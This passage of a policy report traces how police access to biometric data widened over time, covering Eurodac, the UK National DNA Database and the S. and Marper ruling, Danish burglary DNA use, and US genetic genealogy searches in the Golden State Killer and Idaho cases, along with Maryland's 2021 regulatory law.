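- They can skip those checks if a shared EU identity database shows that Eurodac holds the person's data.
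- They no longer have to check the visa database.
- They can search by name, document details or, in some cases, facial image, where previously they needed a fingerprint.
- The explicit ban on agencies that deal only with national security intelligence has gone.
- The three-year limit on searching refugees' records has gone too.

Searches are still limited to serious crime and specific cases, and the verifying authority remains. But an investigator who has only a suspect's name can now request a search. Searches may therefore increase even if the verifying authorities are as strict as before.

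The European Parliament and Council said they wanted police access to be "broader and simpler". This is some evidence that the old conditions had limited searches. It also shows a weakness of effective conditions, since the users they obstruct have a reason to ask for their removal.

In 2013 lawmakers called police access "a change of the original purpose", but in 2024 they called it "a further development to the original purpose". Like the Swedish governments, they made the change sound smaller than it was.

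### The objection to police access and the official answer

Police build forensic DNA databases to solve crimes, but Eurodac holds fingerprints taken from people because they claimed asylum, or because they crossed a border or stayed in a country without permission. They need not have been suspected of a serious crime. Police access therefore exposes them to a kind of search that most citizens don't face. If an asylum seeker and a citizen with no criminal record each leave a fingerprint at a murder scene, the police may be able to identify only the asylum seeker.

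EU institutions knew about this problem. The Commission's evaluation had raised the possibility of indirect discrimination against asylum applicants, and the European Parliament and Council called for monitoring to see whether it occurred. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, also gave them opinions before both expansions, but it could only advise.

In 2005 the Commission argued that police should search Eurodac only for crimes serious enough to justify looking through the records of people with no criminal past. It said the threshold must "always be significantly higher" than for a criminal database. This is reasonable if the threshold stays high. Lawmakers repeated the sentence about the threshold in a 2024 regulation that also removed several of the conditions on police access.

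Police access has a real benefit for investigators, but it is hard to measure because the statistics do not show how many hits led to an arrest or conviction. A match that identifies a murderer could justify a great many searches, so the case for allowing any police access is stronger than the case for loosening the conditions. Loosening them needed evidence that the old rules had made police miss serious criminals. In the regulation, lawmakers cited the growing complexity of cross-border crime but gave no figures for such failures.

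### Three laws, each openly amending the last

The Council wrote Eurodac's original purpose limit, then openly amended it twice with the European Parliament. Lawmakers gave police access, so police did not need to break the rule or stretch its wording.

Parliament had less power over the 2000 regulation than over the later ones, which needed its agreement. According to Statewatch's *Eurodac fingerprints database*, the Council consulted Parliament twice before adopting the 2000 regulation, and Parliament's civil liberties committee approved a report criticising the Council's version. Parliament's veto over the later regulations did not stop either expansion, though it may have helped secure some of the conditions.

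The latest expansion was made openly and over several years. The data protection supervisor gave opinions on it in 2016 and 2020, and the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chair of the LIBE Committee of the European Parliament* (2024) records that national representatives endorsed the final compromise in February 2024. This makes it a poor example of imperceptible change under Koops's definition. The looser search conditions are a better example, because few people outside the field would notice that police no longer had to check the visa database first.

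Openness also protects people less when they have little political power. The people in Eurodac are not EU citizens, so they generally cannot vote for the governments or the Parliament that decide how to use their fingerprints. If they gain EU citizenship, and with it a full vote, Eurodac deletes their records.

All three regulations allow Eurodac to be used "only" for listed purposes. This restriction binds the officials who run and search the system, but lawmakers can still add purposes to the list.

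## The UK National DNA Database: expansion and partial reversal

EU lawmakers have mostly widened the use of Eurodac since it opened. The UK's National DNA Database also expanded through a series of laws, but Parliament later reversed part of that expansion. After the UK lost a human rights case in 2008, it destroyed about 7.75 million DNA samples and deleted about 1.77 million profiles.

### Samples and profiles

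Police usually take a DNA sample by swabbing the inside of someone's cheek. The sample contains the person's whole genetic code, including information about their health and relatives. A laboratory measures the sample at a few points, currently 16 plus a marker for sex, and records the results as a string of numbers called a profile. The database holds the profiles and compares them with profiles from crime scenes.

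A DNA profile reveals relatively little, but a laboratory can run new tests on the sample it came from whenever science or the law allows. Lord Justice Waller, a British appeal judge, saw this as a reason to keep samples, because laboratories could use them to upgrade old profiles and extract new markers. In his opinion, quoted by the European Court of Human Rights in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), he also described the fear that scientists might one day search samples for a tendency to commit crimes. He thought the risk was small because any new use would have to comply with human rights law.

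### From convicted people to everyone arrested

The database opened in April 1995. Police could take DNA without consent from anyone charged with a "recordable" offence, a category that includes some minor offences. They could keep it indefinitely if the person was found guilty or accepted a caution. Otherwise, they had to destroy the sample and the profile when the case ended. Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* traces how later laws removed that duty.

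| Law | Whose DNA police could keep | Profiles held |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | People with a conviction or caution | About 737,000 (2000) |
| 2001 | Also people charged but not convicted | 2.1 million (March 2003) |
| 2003 | Also anyone arrested for a recordable offence, from the age of ten | 3.1 million (March 2005) |

By 2008 the database held 5.6 million profiles, though about one in seven was a duplicate. A year later it covered roughly 10% of the population of England and Wales.

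Before 2001, police sometimes kept DNA samples they should have destroyed. In a 1999 case, one of these samples led to a rape conviction. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that judges could decide case by case whether to exclude evidence from an unlawfully kept sample, so police who broke the rule might still be able to use the sample to get a conviction.

In two other cases, DNA linked one suspect to a rape and another to a murder, but prosecutors could not use the matches because the law had required police to destroy the data. The public was upset, and Parliament changed the law in 2001. These cases were a strong argument for expansion because the victims were identifiable and the harm to them was obvious, while the harm to an innocent person whose DNA the police keep is much harder to see.

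The database's official purpose, solving crimes, hardly changed during this period. The main change was in whose DNA it held. In 2000 the prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted it to include "virtually the entire active criminal population", but later laws also brought in many people who had committed no crime. In 2009 the Labour MP Diane Abbott complained that the database had "emerged sideways and incrementally", without the parliamentary scrutiny it deserved.

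### How small steps add up

Norway considerably expanded its own DNA database in September 2008. Dahl and Sætnan (2009), in *It all happened so slowly*, used it as their main case of function creep and looked to England and Wales for signs of where other countries might be heading. They attribute creep partly to inventive users and adaptable technology, and argue that the "moral terrain" shifts once a surveillance system is in place.

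The British case fits this last point well. In 1995, keeping the DNA of someone police had arrested but never charged would have been a large step. By 2003 it looked modest, because police were already keeping the DNA of people acquitted in court.

Inventive users can start the process, as they did in Denmark. When the Danish database opened in 2000, police could register only people charged with certain serious crimes, such as murder and sexual assault. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, describes how police on the island of Bornholm used it against burglars, even though they could not register burglary suspects. The law let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could produce a profile from the saliva on cigarette butts and bottles, which burglars often left behind.

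The Bornholm police stored profiles from burglary scenes and compared each new suspect's DNA with them. In early 2001 one man matched four of the profiles, and police eventually charged him with 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and Copenhagen police used it to link drug dealers to the stalls they abandoned during raids. By 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries far outnumbered all the other profiles combined. In 2005 parliament let police register burglars, dealers and most other people charged with crimes that carry a prison sentence.

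The Bornholm police followed the wording of the law but defeated its purpose, and parliament then legalised something close to what they were already doing. An AI company could face similar pressure if vetted users found a popular use that its rules neither permitted nor clearly banned.

### Relatives, ethnicity and research

A DNA database can also help police find people who are not in it. If a crime-scene profile matches nobody, software can look for partial matches that might belong to the offender's parent, child or sibling, a method called familial searching. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, warned in 2007 that familial searching could reveal family relationships that people had hidden or did not know about.

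The council was also worried about two other uses. Police could estimate a suspect's ethnic origin from a crime-scene profile, because officers recorded the apparent ethnicity of everyone they sampled. Researchers used the data for studies unconnected to any investigation. At the time, the law restricted use to broad purposes such as "the prevention or detection of crime", which left police much room to find new uses.

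Familial searching is still rare. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025), which oversees the database, counted 39 such searches in the year to March 2025. The board's chair or a nominee must approve each one. This is prior authorisation, but it has the same weakness as Eurodac's verifying authorities because the current chair is a senior police officer. Research also still has an official route, since the government's *Forensic Information Databases Service* page lists guidance on it.

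Direct access to the database is also restricted. In March 2025, only 32 vetted staff had it, and none were police officers. Police submit DNA through laboratories and learn of any matches. This is much like structured access to an AI model.

### S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom

In January 2001 police in Sheffield arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery. A court acquitted him that June. In March police arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner, but the couple reconciled and prosecutors dropped the case. Both asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA. The police refused, and S. and Marper lost their challenges to that refusal in three British courts.

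In the House of Lords, Lord Steyn doubted that keeping the material interfered with private life, and thought any interference was very modest. He considered possible future misuse irrelevant because judges could deal with new scientific developments when they arrived.

In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for S. and Marper, holding that keeping DNA samples and profiles indefinitely from people without convictions violated their right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court considered storing the material an interference with that right even if nobody used it. It found samples especially intrusive because they contained so much genetic and health information. Profiles contained less information, but police could use them to look for relatives and infer ethnic origin.

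The court also disagreed with Lord Steyn about how to treat possible future uses of the samples. Genetics was advancing so quickly that the court could not rule out new harms that nobody could yet predict, so it counted later uses as a present reason for concern. This matters for function creep because people who wait for a new use to appear before objecting usually have to argue against a system that others already rely on.

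An interference can still be lawful if it is proportionate, and the court accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim. But it objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" nature of the British rules. Police could keep the data forever, however minor the suspected offence and however young the suspect. Acquitted people had little chance of getting their data removed, and no independent body reviewed whether keeping it was justified. The court also worried about the stigma of treating innocent people, particularly children, like convicted criminals.

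Other countries' laws strengthened the case. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be the only jurisdictions in the Council of Europe that indefinitely kept the DNA of any suspect of any age. Even Scotland kept unconvicted people's DNA only if they were suspected of certain violent or sexual offences, and only for a limited time. The government replied that Britain was ahead of the others in using DNA. The court answered that a country claiming to pioneer a technology "bears special responsibility" for striking the right balance.

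The court ruled only on people without convictions, so it did not decide how long Britain could keep the DNA of convicted people.

### The 2012 Act

The Labour government responded slowly. In 2009 it proposed to destroy all samples once laboratories had made profiles from them, which went further than the ruling required. But it also wanted to keep the profiles of unconvicted people for six years, and in some cases twelve. It planned to do this through ministerial regulations until two parliamentary committees objected that the issue was too important to be decided that way. Parliament passed a version of the plan in 2010, but Labour lost the general election before it could carry the plan out.

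The new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats included many critics of what they called the "database state", and it also wanted to cut spending. Its Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 set shorter limits for England and Wales:

| Person | How long police may keep the profile |
|---|---|
| Adult convicted of any recordable offence | Indefinitely |
| Child convicted of a first minor offence | Five years plus any time in custody, or indefinitely after a long sentence |
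| Charged with a more serious offence but not convicted | Up to three years, plus two if a judge agrees |
| Arrested for a more serious offence but not charged | Normally no retention, but up to three years if the biometrics commissioner agrees, plus two if a judge agrees |
| Arrested for or charged with a minor offence but not convicted | No retention after a search of the database |

The Act created an independent biometrics commissioner. Police must normally destroy samples within six months, though they can apply to keep one longer if a case requires it.

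The government had laboratories destroy the DNA samples in batches at weekends between December 2012 and September 2013. This was fairly easy because almost every sample had to be destroyed, so nobody had to check each person's history. It also saved money, as the Home Office estimated that destroying a sample cost three pence and storing one cost 90 pence a year. The commissioner did not check every freezer, but saw no reason to doubt that the laboratories had complied, partly because they had little commercial incentive to keep the samples.

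The profiles were much harder to deal with. Officials had to compare the DNA database with police arrest and conviction records, and found no matching record for 504,000 profiles. They deleted these first, then worked through the profiles of people with one arrest and people with several. Even afterwards, the police computer could not reliably apply the new rules. Skinner and Wienroth report that the commissioner called full compliance "an impossible task" and acknowledged that police had wrongly kept thousands of people's records and wrongly erased a smaller number. Police received guidance to check that a match was lawful before acting on it.

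The rule on profiles depends on accurate records, working software and someone to check the results. A later government could also relax it, and the profiles would still be there to use. Once a sample has been destroyed, however, no government can get new information from it.

The database's next planned expansion shows the benefit of destroying samples. In 2024–25 the strategy board approved adding markers from the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers, and officials concluded that this needed no change in the law. If laboratories had kept the old samples, they could have tested millions of men for the new markers. Police would now need a fresh swab from most men already in the database. But Parliament could still let police keep new samples, so destroying samples protects people's past data better than their future data.

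### Was this an ending?

Skinner and Wienroth argue that the destruction helped the database survive. The government largely ended the dispute about whether the database was legitimate by giving up the samples and the profiles of many innocent people. It also avoided a debate about indefinitely keeping the profile of every convicted adult, however minor the offence. By 2016 the database covered more than five million people, more than at the time of the 2008 ruling.

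The database has kept growing. It held 7.2 million profiles in March 2024, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board's *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024*, and 7.4 million a year later. After allowing for duplicates, the later figure represents about 6.15 million people across the UK. In the latest year, laboratories added about 336,000 people's profiles and officials deleted about 157,000.

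Most of this growth probably does not breach the 2012 limits. The deletions show that the rules still have a large effect, but convicted adults' profiles stay on the database indefinitely, so the total tends to rise. Scotland, which the coalition had taken as its model, has a similar problem because it keeps convicted people's DNA until their 100th birthday or three years after death, whichever is sooner. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *DNA joint assurance review* found this policy disproportionate, and the policy was under review.

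The evidence of drift is clearer in national security cases. A chief police officer who considers an unconvicted person a risk to national security can keep that person's DNA and fingerprints for up to five years at a time. The biometrics commissioner reviews these decisions and can order the police to destroy the data. But an earlier government introduced a bill to abolish the commissioner's post and transfer this work to another body. The bill failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the post was empty from August 2024 to July 2025.

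Police could lawfully keep the data while they waited for a review. Francesca Whitelaw, who filled the post temporarily, found about 550 decisions waiting when she arrived. In *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* (2026), she says she reviewed 136 of them, approved 115, ordered the data destroyed in four cases and questioned the other 17. New decisions arrived faster than she could review them, and the backlog had reached 677 when she left. For almost a year, nobody did the independent review that the 2012 Act required, even though the Act had not changed.

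One limit that kept working was the automatic deletion of national security data from the police computer system when the permission to keep it expired. With no commissioner in post, officials feared losing data that police still wanted, so they sent the expiring cases back to chief officers for a new decision. Automatic deletion forced the police to reconsider, but it could not replace an independent reviewer.

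Police also increasingly ask to keep the DNA of people they have arrested but not charged. They made 195 applications to the commissioner in 2023 and 221 in 2024, and about a fifth of the 2024 applications concerned children. These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of people arrested each year. Requiring an application for each person seems to have kept this exception small.

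Parliament has also loosened the national security rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill, including provisions on biometric data retention*, a law in force since June 2025 lets authorities keep more material linked to foreign offences. They may also keep overseas police data indefinitely if it does not directly identify the person. The changes are narrow and technical, like Sweden's safeguard rollbacks.

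Police collections of custody photographs have meanwhile grown with much less resistance. Skinner and Wienroth note that the police facial image database held almost 20 million images by the late 2010s, while public debate concentrated on DNA. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board now plans to put such images on the same platform as fingerprints, with automatic deletion, and to make them searchable by facial recognition.

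### A European expansion that stalled

British profiles also have many new users abroad. In 2005 seven EU countries signed the Prüm Convention to let their police search one another's DNA databases, and in 2008 the EU made much of it law for all members. The network was due by August 2011, but five years later it only partly worked and Denmark was still not fully connected.

Bøge and Lauritsen attribute the delay to several mismatches between countries. Some countries had no DNA database, and some governments could not find a majority to change their laws. Laboratories in different countries measured different parts of the genome, so comparing millions of profiles risked false matches. Many countries had also built their own software, which could not communicate with other countries' systems and was slow and expensive to replace.

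Most of these obstacles were practical. Incompatible systems delayed the expansion by years, but they were a weaker safeguard than a rule against it, because they disappeared as countries agreed common standards and replaced their software. Britain joined in 2019, stayed in after leaving the EU, and by March 2025 could exchange DNA data with all 27 member states. The first search is anonymous, and police exchange names and other details only after a confirmed match. In 2024–25 Britain sent EU countries the profiles of 658 people with convictions and 140 without.

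### Did a bigger database solve more crimes?

The British government told the European court that expanding the database had been enormously valuable. By September 2005 it held 181,000 profiles that police would have had to destroy under the pre-2001 rules. Of these, 8,251 had matched DNA from crime scenes, in cases that included 109 murders and 116 rapes.

The European Court of Human Rights found these figures impressive but incomplete, because they did not show how many matches led to convictions or how many convictions depended on keeping innocent people's DNA. In most of the cases the government described, a suspect's new profile had matched DNA from an earlier crime. Police could have found that match by searching once and then deleting the profile. The court still accepted that the larger database had helped to some extent.

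The 2012 Act preserves much of this benefit, because police still compare every arrested person's profile with unsolved crimes before deleting it. They lose only the chance to link an unconvicted person to a later crime, though that could matter a great deal in a particular case.

The database makes a modest overall contribution because most investigations do not involve DNA from a crime scene. In 2024–25, the number of routine matches was equal to 0.3% of recorded crimes, but 3.4% for burglary and 26% for murder, manslaughter and attempted murder, so the database matters much more for some serious crimes. In a pilot study of some police forces, only 28.3% of matches led to the crime being solved. Another 53.1% of cases ended with insufficient evidence, and in 12.1% the person had a legitimate reason for having been at the scene.

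None of these figures isolates the effect of expansion, and officials do not record how many convictions DNA helps to secure. The best available test is the deletion of 1.77 million profiles under the 2012 Act. Afterwards, the share of new crime-scene profiles that matched someone continued to rise, and it was 65.7% in 2024–25. Better laboratory methods may explain part of the rise, so it does not prove that the deletions did no harm. But if keeping innocent people's profiles had been as important as the government claimed, deleting so many should have caused a noticeable fall in that share.

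### Why the United States had no such ruling

Congress authorised a national DNA database in 1994. At first the federal government collected DNA from convicted offenders, but a 2005 law extended collection to people under federal arrest and to non-citizens in detention. Most immigration detainees remained exempt in practice until the Justice Department ended that exemption in 2020. As with Eurodac, the government could now hold the genetic data of people it did not suspect of any serious crime.

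The leading US Supreme Court case is *Maryland v. King* (2013). Police arrested Alonzo King for assault in 2009 and swabbed his cheek, and his profile matched DNA from an unsolved 2003 rape. He argued that the swab violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advances in DNA Analysis* (2025), the court agreed that the swab was a search but found it reasonable. It compared swabbing to fingerprinting and held that the government's interest in identifying people in custody outweighed the minor intrusion.

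That comparison understates what the database does. The important result in King's case was that police solved a six-year-old rape, which goes well beyond confirming a detainee's identity.

The two courts also answered different questions. The Supreme Court decided whether police could take and analyse King's DNA, while the European court decided whether police could keep people's DNA after their cases had ended. Article 8 protects private life in general, so the European judges could treat storage itself as a harm and consider what police might later do with the samples. The Fourth Amendment covers searches and seizures, which makes it harder to challenge what the government does with data it has already obtained lawfully. The European judges could also point to the many neighbouring countries that managed with stricter rules.

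The court limited its decision in *King* to people arrested on good evidence for a serious offence, so it did not settle whether the government may take DNA from someone it holds only for immigration reasons. But American courts have generally upheld DNA collection laws, and no Supreme Court ruling has forced a mass deletion like Britain's.

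## GEDmatch and police searches of family-history DNA

British and American police built their own DNA databases under legislation. Since 2018, American police have also searched databases that members of the public created to trace their ancestors. At first, the websites' terms of service were almost the only limits on these searches. Investigators broke those terms several times, and in the best-known case the judge still let prosecutors use the resulting evidence.

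GEDmatch, a free website, is the database most closely associated with these searches. People upload their DNA results there from testing companies such as Ancestry and 23andMe to find relatives who tested with other companies.

### How a cousin's DNA can identify a suspect

A police DNA profile covers about 20 points in the genome. A family-history test reads more than half a million points called SNPs, where people's DNA often differs by a single letter. Relatives inherit some identical stretches of DNA from shared ancestors, so software can estimate how closely two people are related from the total length of those stretches, measured in centimorgans.

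To look for a suspect, a laboratory makes a SNP profile from crime-scene DNA and a genealogist uploads it to the website, which lists the members who share DNA with the unknown person. If the best match is a second cousin, the two probably have a pair of great-grandparents in common. The genealogist identifies those great-grandparents from birth, marriage and death records, traces their descendants to the present, and rules out most of them by age, sex and place of residence. The cousin's profile provides only a lead. For evidence, police can pick up something a suspect has thrown away, such as a cup, and compare the DNA on it with the crime-scene sample by the ordinary police method.

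The method works best with third cousins or closer. Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients' data from police* reports that matches with fifth cousins and beyond may be false and can draw innocent people into an investigation. Even so, a fairly small database lets police identify many people through relatives. The Federal Judicial Center's *Non-Law-Enforcement Database Searches* cites an early estimate that police could identify at least 60% of Americans of European ancestry this way, although only a fraction of the population had uploaded any DNA.

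Consent is difficult even when everyone follows the rules, because a member who agrees to police searches also exposes cousins who never agreed. Natalie Ram, a law professor at the University of Maryland, calls the technique "fundamentally a search of all of us" in The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out*.

### The Golden State Killer and the Utah exception

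In April 2018 police arrested Joseph James DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer", who had committed more than a dozen murders across California in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had searched GEDmatch, which did not then warn its members that police might do so. The matches that led to DeAngelo came from another company, MyHeritage, but the public learned this only after the case was over. The genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter had uploaded the killer's DNA to MyHeritage without telling the company. She said that Steve Kramer, an FBI lawyer, had approved this because he thought police could go wherever the public could.

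GEDmatch then allowed police searches in murder and rape cases. Within about a year, police had used the technique to charge at least 50 people with those crimes.

GEDmatch soon made an exception to its limit on police searches. In November 2018 someone broke into a church in Utah and choked an elderly organist until she lost consciousness. GEDmatch's co-founder Curtis Rogers let police search for the attacker without telling members, and the search led to the arrest of a 17-year-old. Rogers later said the case "was as close to a homicide as you can get". His reasons were understandable, but members had relied on a limit that he could set aside on his own.

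After an outcry, GEDmatch opted every member out of police searches on 18 May 2019 and invited members to opt back in. It also widened its definition of violent crime to include robbery, aggravated assault and some manslaughter. Police therefore had far fewer profiles to search but could search them in more kinds of cases, including ones like the Utah case.

Two weeks later, about 40,000 of GEDmatch's more than 1.2 million profiles were open to police. At a rival database, FamilyTreeDNA, police could search members' profiles unless they opted out, and only 1.6% had. The default setting seems to have mattered more than members' opinions. In a 2018 survey of more than 1,500 people, 91% supported police searches for violent crimes, but only 46% supported them for non-violent crimes.

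CeCe Moore, a prominent genealogist who works with police, compared the change to "burning libraries", because dead members could never opt in. But the change did not end police searches. By 2023, the genealogist and privacy advocate Leah Larkin estimated that about 700,000 GEDmatch profiles were open to police.

### A warrant, a hack and new terms

In 2019 a Florida judge granted an investigator a warrant to search all of GEDmatch, including the profiles of people who had not opted in. The Federal Judicial Center points out that the investigator had already searched the database before the opt-in rule and wanted to recover the matches he or she had seen then. The search was so less sweeping than the warrant suggests, but it still showed that a website's promise to its members does not bind a court. Companies can contest such demands. Ancestry challenged both criminal subpoenas it received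 for its DNA database in the second half of 2020, and the authorities withdrew them.

In July 2020 a hack briefly opened all 1.45 million GEDmatch profiles to police matching, although only about 280,000 members had agreed to it. GEDmatch's owner, the forensic company Verogen, took the site offline. The members' choices depended on a software setting that an intruder could change for everyone at once.

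GEDmatch changed its terms again in January 2021 and opted everyone in to searches to identify human remains. The purpose is sympathetic, but people who had kept their profiles out of all police searches were now included in one kind without having chosen to be.

### Genealogists who reached opted-out profiles

In 2023 The Intercept reported that some genealogists had used a flaw in GEDmatch to see the profiles of members who had opted out. According to messages the news site reviewed, they included Moore and Margaret Press, who co-founded the DNA Doe Project, a volunteer group that identifies bodies. Press had described using an opted-out profile to identify someone and finding a way to keep that quiet. Moore's representative said the article contained "inaccurate information and misrepresentations", according to Biometric Update's *GEDmatch loophole allows the police to access user DNA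 without their consent*.

Another genealogist, Cairenn Binder, admitted at a conference that she had used the flaw "maybe up to a dozen" times. By then she was running a college's certificate programme in the subject.

Press acknowledged, in *From Our Founder, Margaret Press*, that the group had viewed opted-out profiles between May 2019 and January 2021. She called the flaw that allowed this a bug and said her team had used the tools as GEDmatch designed them. According to The Legal Genealogist's *… and past time for an attitude change*, she also wrote that the group had had "no rules other than our own sense of justice", and the group had not reported the flaw to GEDmatch. The group's access ended in the same month that GEDmatch opened every profile to searches aimed at identifying human remains. The new rule permitted much of what the group had already been doing, as a later rule did for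 the Danish police who used their DNA database against burglars.

The Legal Genealogist's *… but no consequences* reported Verogen's confirmation that a small number of genealogists had got round its settings and broken its terms. The genealogists had suffered some public embarrassment, but the terms of service provided for no fine or prosecution, and members would have struggled to find out that the genealogists had viewed their profiles.

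### The FBI's search in the Idaho murders

The US Justice Department adopted an interim policy on these searches in 2019. It limited them mainly to violent crimes, such as murder and rape, and to identifying remains. Police had to try their own DNA databases first, identify themselves to the family-history website, and use only websites that told members about police searches. According to Boing Boing's *New federal rules will limit police searches of DNA ancestry databases* (2019), a final policy was expected in 2020, but a bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in May 2026 still referred to the interim one.

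The FBI broke the policy in its best-known case since the Golden State Killer. On 13 November 2022 someone stabbed four University of Idaho students to death and left a knife sheath beside two of them. Police found a man's DNA on the sheath but no match in the national police database.

They turned to Othram, a private laboratory, which followed the policy. It searched FamilyTreeDNA and GEDmatch Pro, the version of GEDmatch open to police. The closest match it found shared only 70.7 centimorgans with the unknown man, which typically means two people share a great-great-grandparent. Othram wanted DNA from one of four brothers on the family tree, but he refused.

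The FBI took over on 10 December. It uploaded a larger profile to several databases, including MyHeritage and the part of GEDmatch closed to police. According to The Star's *To identify suspect in Idaho killings, FBI used restricted consumer DNA data* (2025), investigators found a much closer match, at 250 centimorgans. On 19 December, the FBI gave Idaho police the name of Bryan Kohberger, a doctoral student in criminology. DNA from his parents' rubbish and then a swab from his cheek linked him to the sheath.

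GEDmatch and MyHeritage controlled their own servers, just as OpenAI controls access to its models. But an uploaded profile does not show whether it came from a hobbyist or a crime scene, so the ban depended largely on police being honest about who they were.

### Why the judge did not exclude the evidence

Kohberger asked the court to suppress the genetic evidence and everything that police had found because of it. The judge refused in February 2025. The Ada County District Court's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Suppress* (2025) gives these reasons:

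1. **Kohberger had no privacy right in the DNA on the sheath.** He did not claim to own the sheath or know about it, so in law he had abandoned the DNA on it. Even without abandonment, nobody can reasonably expect privacy in crime-scene DNA that police analyse to identify a suspect. Following *Maryland v. King*, the court considered what police had done with the DNA, not everything it could have revealed.
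2. **He had no privacy right in his relatives' DNA.** Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and the FBI had searched profiles that belonged to other people.
3. **The relatives had shared their DNA with the public.** Hundreds of thousands of other members could compare their profiles with it. It made no difference that the databases excluded police, because sharing information with even one outsider can end its constitutional protection.
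4. **Breaking the websites' terms did not violate the constitution.** The companies, or perhaps their members, might be able to sue the FBI, but that would be a civil dispute.
5. **Breaking the Justice Department's policy did not violate it either.** Police rules vary too much from place to place to define constitutional rights. The policy also described itself as "internal guidance" that created no rights and placed no legal limits on investigators.

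The judge added that any further restrictions were a matter for the legislature. A Minnesota court had reached the same conclusion about MyHeritage's terms in 2021. Kohberger pleaded guilty in July 2025.

The decision is fairly conventional constitutional law, but it leaves the databases' members with very little protection. Kohberger could ask a judge to exclude evidence, but the FBI had searched the data of other members, who were not on trial and so had no evidence to exclude. They could try to sue, but they would first have to learn of the search. Idaho prosecutors took months to disclose that investigators had used genealogy, and then argued that they did not have to name the databases.

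The companies knew about the breach once it became public, but neither responded to reporters' questions about it. Verogen, as a forensic company, had little commercial reason to sue the FBI.

Kramer, who had approved the MyHeritage search in 2018, defended the FBI again. He described the policy as a framework and said investigators might need to go further in a serious case with few other options. The law professor Erin Murphy thought police were learning from the lack of repercussions that "the rules have no meaning". Her criticism is hard to answer because the policy was written for murders, and if investigators may ignore it whenever a murder is serious enough, it does not restrain them in the cases it covers.

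### Maryland's genealogy law

Maryland chose to put its limits into law. Its 2021 act was the first in the world to regulate these searches comprehensively, according to Ram, Murphy and Suter (2021), in *Regulating forensic genetic genealogy*. They praise it as a model, though Ram had worked with lawmakers on it. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 17-102*, sets these conditions:

- A judge must approve each search in advance, on the basis of a sworn statement that a prosecutor has also approved.
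- The crime must be murder, rape, a serious sexual offence or an act that poses a substantial and continuing threat to public safety or national security.
- Police must first have tried the state and national DNA databases. Unless there is a continuing threat, they must also have pursued reasonable leads.
- They may search only databases that warn members about police use and obtain their express consent.
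- The state must license the laboratory and the genealogist.
- When a case is over, the court must order everyone involved to destroy the samples and genetic data.

Unauthorised disclosure carries up to five years in prison, and deliberately failing to destroy data carries up to one. People can claim at least $5,000 if their data is wrongly collected, disclosed or kept, which gives relatives a remedy they lacked in Idaho. The act does not specifically require judges to exclude evidence, though it lets prosecutors appeal if a judge does. That omission could matter elsewhere. In Idaho, according to the order there, courts exclude evidence to enforce the constitution, not statutes.

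The act also requires annual reports. The first had no figures on searches. For 2022, the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention, Youth, and Victim Services' *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2022 Letter* (2023) counted one case that met the law's requirements. More detailed figures appear in the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2024 Report* (2025) and its successor, the *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2025 Report* (2026):

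| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 17 | 15 |
| Requests approved | 17 | 15 |
| Suspects identified | 6 | 4 |
| Arrests by the following spring | 1, with 2 more pending | None, with 1 pending |
| Convictions by the following spring | 0 | 0 |
| Other people who gave DNA samples | 15 | 6 |
| Reported cost of outside work | $92,908 (14 cases) | $108,137 (11 cases) |

Police seem to use the technique sparingly, given the small numbers, but the office says it receives little data and that awareness of the technique is limited. Cost may restrain police as much as the law does, since outside work averaged nearly $10,000 a case in 2025.

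The 100% approval rate is harder to interpret. Prosecutors may bring only strong cases, but judges also have little discretion, because under the act a court "shall" authorise a search once the sworn statement meets the criteria. One search approved in 2025 was for a drug distribution case, which could qualify under the act only as a substantial and continuing threat.

In eight of the 15 cases that year, police had not pursued other leads. This may have been lawful, because the act waives that requirement for continuing threats and, since 2024, for searches that only identify dead or missing people. But the office did not publish how many of the eight cases fell under either exception, so outsiders cannot tell whether judges enforced the requirement.

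### The licences that nobody issued

The licensing requirement failed without any change in the law. The health department was supposed to set licensing standards by October 2022. In March 2022, the head of its Office of Health Care Quality wrote that the office had received no staff or money for the work, "so we are unable to implement it at this time". The department also suspended the task force that was drafting the rules.

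WMAR-2 News obtained the emails through public records requests for *Maryland Quietly Shelves Parts Of Genealogy Privacy Law*. In one, an official responsible for laboratories complained that nobody had consulted the office and added, "I don't even agree with most of what's in it". The governor's spokesperson blamed the law's poor drafting and lack of funding. In December 2025 officials found that they needed a licensing board, but there was still no budget for one. Searches went ahead in the meantime, although the act requires laboratories and genealogists to have licences.

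A 2025 bill put more direct pressure on the leads rule. It would have replaced the rule with a statement that the offender's identity was unknown, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025). That would have removed most of the last-resort requirement, because police rarely need genealogy when they already know who committed a crime. The House passed this version 136 to 0.

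The Senate amended the bill, and the final law kept the leads rule, added the new statement, and specified that police need not exhaust every lead. The change took effect in October 2025. It may only have clarified the word "reasonable", but it also makes it easier for police to answer a judge who asks what else they have tried.

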